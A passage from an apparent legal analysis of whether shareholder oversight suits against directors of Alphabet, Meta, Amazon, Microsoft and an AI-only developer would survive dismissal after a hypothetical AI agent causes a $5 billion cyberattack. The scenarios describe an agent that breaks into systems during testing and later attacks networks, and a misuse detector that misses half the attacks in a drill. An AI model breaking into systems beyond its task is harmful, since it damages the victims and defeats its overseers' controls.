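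The directors would have the stronger argument there. The plaintiff would do better with a narrower one. Alphabet trains models that almost certainly meet the legal thresholds, sells them through a business that earns more than a quarter of Alphabet's operating profit, and has published a framework that lists cyberattacks as a danger. These facts are more specific than the evidence that satisfied McCormick in the Regions case.

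The defendants' remaining argument is that a $5 billion loss would be small for Alphabet, equal to about 11 days of its operating profit. But Regions' loss was also small relative to the bank, and the size of a loss does not establish what the directors knew beforehand. A judge who had to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor would probably accept that the risk was mission critical, though another judge could reasonably disagree.

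### Meta

Meta's advertising business would continue if the company withdrew Muse Wonder. The plaintiff would cite Meta's capital spending and the directors would point to Reality Labs, but neither shows what the directors knew about the dangers of frontier models.

The plaintiff's best answer would be a director's own words. According to Platkin LLP, Zuckerberg has acknowledged safety concerns about superhuman AI, including its misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons. His remark serves much the same purpose as David Calhoun's interviews in the first Boeing suit, but it is evidence only of what one director knew.

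At Meta, evidence of what one director knew might help a plaintiff more than it would elsewhere. If a majority of the board could not judge Zuckerberg impartially, the plaintiff could proceed without the board's consent by showing that he faced likely liability, even if no other director did. In the privacy case, Laster doubted that the directors were independent of Zuckerberg, but SB 21 has since made this argument harder to make.

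### Amazon and Microsoft

If an attack came from Amazon's or Microsoft's own model, the first factual question would be whether the company used enough computation in training to come under the frontier AI laws. If the company used less than California's and New York's threshold, the plaintiff would lose the most specific evidence that the risk was central. EU law might still cover the model because its threshold is lower.

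Amazon's published framework would help the plaintiff, but the defendants could describe the model as one product among thousands. They could cite the narrow view that AmerisourceBergen's special committee took of the syringe pharmacy, while the plaintiff would rely on Glasscock's broader view from 2020. The broader view worked because AmerisourceBergen's whole business was drugs. Amazon earns most of its revenue from retail, so the same reasoning would apply less naturally to its frontier AI. The plaintiff would have a somewhat stronger case at Microsoft, which has put its AI agents and most of its other business in one segment, though Washington law gives its directors an additional defense.

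If the agent ran on a partner's model, the source of the loss would matter. *Marchner* would probably protect Microsoft's directors if the company's stake in OpenAI lost value. Refunds to customers of Microsoft's own agent would be a loss from its own business, so the plaintiff could compare that business to AmerisourceBergen's opioid business, but only if some law required Microsoft to guard against misuse.

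### A board that heard nothing

Now suppose that the company had an audit committee responsible for legal compliance, but nobody had ever reported to the board about catastrophic risk.

Whether this suit survived could depend on whether the judge considered the risk mission critical. If so, the judge would look for a board-level system covering this particular risk and find none. Otherwise, the committee would probably be enough to defeat the claim.

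The defendants would cite the SolarWinds case, which would help most at a company like Meta, where a committee already oversees generative AI. But SolarWinds's directors had received at least one briefing, unlike the directors in this example. If employees had filed safety reports that never reached the directors, the company might also have broken SB 53.

Stanford Law School finds a bad-faith problem if directors heard about SB 53 and ignored it, but not if the company's lawyers never told them about it. This distinction works for red-flag claims. It is too generous to directors in a reporting-system claim about a mission critical risk, because Blue Bell's directors had not heard about the listeria either.

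The plaintiff would also have to connect the board's silence to the $5 billion loss. If the company's testers had seen the agent break into networks but had no way to tell the board, the directors might have delayed the release had they known. If nobody at the company had seen any sign of the problem, the defendants could argue that the board would have learned nothing from a reporting system.

### A board that received reports and acted

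Suppose instead that a safety committee met every quarter. In the spring it learned that the agent sometimes broke into systems during tests. The directors delayed the release by two months and paid for more safeguards, after which the problem became rarer but did not disappear. They approved the release, and the attack followed.

The plaintiff would say that the directors knowingly released a dangerous product. This serious accusation might persuade the public, but Boeing's directors won the second suit despite a similar record of warnings and incomplete fixes.

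On this record, a judge would probably dismiss the claim against all the companies, including the AI-only developer. Calling the risk mission critical would not help the plaintiff, because the board did what directors must do about a mission-critical risk. The result would change if releasing the agent with a known flaw was itself illegal and the directors knew it. For example, the company might have promised in its framework not to release a model that failed this test.

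### A board that knew of a violation

In the last version, the company promises in its framework to test every new agent for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In March, managers tell the directors that the company has skipped the tests for three releases to keep up with competitors. Its lawyers advise that this violates SB 53. The board lets the practice continue, and one of the untested agents carries out the attack in September.

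This is the plaintiff's best case, and it barely depends on whether the risk is labeled "mission critical." As in the Regions case, the directors protected income by letting illegal conduct continue, and under *Massey* the small penalty would not be a defense. McCormick described a red flag as a warning about a central compliance risk, so the defendants have some room to argue that the subject was peripheral, but a judge is unlikely to excuse a knowing violation for that reason.

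The directors' most serious argument would be that the violation was a technicality, because SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework and the company could have dropped the promise lawfully. But it would have had to publish the change and justify it, which might have alarmed customers and regulators. By leaving the promise in place, the directors kept the benefit of having made it.

They would have a better argument if the violation were unrelated to the attack. A company that filed a report with the state two weeks late has broken the law, but the late filing did not cause the attack. Stockholders might then recover the penalty for the late filing but not the $5 billion.

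Skipping a promised test would not violate SB 53 if the model fell below the law's computing threshold. The plaintiff might instead rely on general laws against deceptive business practices, as Bonta did when he accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. If the agent ran on a partner's model, the plaintiff would need to show a violation by the company that sold the agent, not just by the partner.

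Such a claim depends on documents showing what the directors knew. Regions gave the stockholder nearly 20,000 pages before the suit, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*. Stockholders now have less access to such records, so a plaintiff with an equally good case might be unable to prove it.

### Where the label changes the result

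The grid predicts whether each suit would survive a motion to dismiss, not whether the directors would be liable.

| | Board heard nothing | Board received reports and acted | Board knew of a violation and left it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only developer | Survives because of the label, which is hardly in dispute | Dismissed with or without the label | Survives with or without the label |
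| Alphabet | Probably survives with the label, dismissed without it | Dismissed with or without the label | Survives with or without the label |
| Meta | Could go either way with the label, dismissed without it | Dismissed with or without the label | Survives with or without the label |
| Amazon or Microsoft, own model | Might survive with the label, but a judge is less likely to apply it | Dismissed with or without the label | Survives if the law covers the model |
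| Amazon or Microsoft, partner's model | Probably dismissed | Dismissed with or without the label | Survives only if the company itself broke the law |

The predictions for Alphabet and Meta in the "heard nothing" column are the least certain because they depend on whether a judge describes the business broadly or narrowly.

Many real boards would fall between these columns. Suppose the company uses another AI system to detect misuse of its agents, and the directors receive a quarterly report showing few alerts. Managers then tell them the detector missed half the attacks in a drill. The directors note the result and move on.

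The plaintiff could use Matera's argument about failing software, and the defendants would cite the MetLife case, in which directors did not have to fix a reported weakness at once. The "mission critical" label could matter here even though the board had a reporting system, because a judge might accept that defense from a company that treats the agent as a minor product and reject it from one that sells nothing else.
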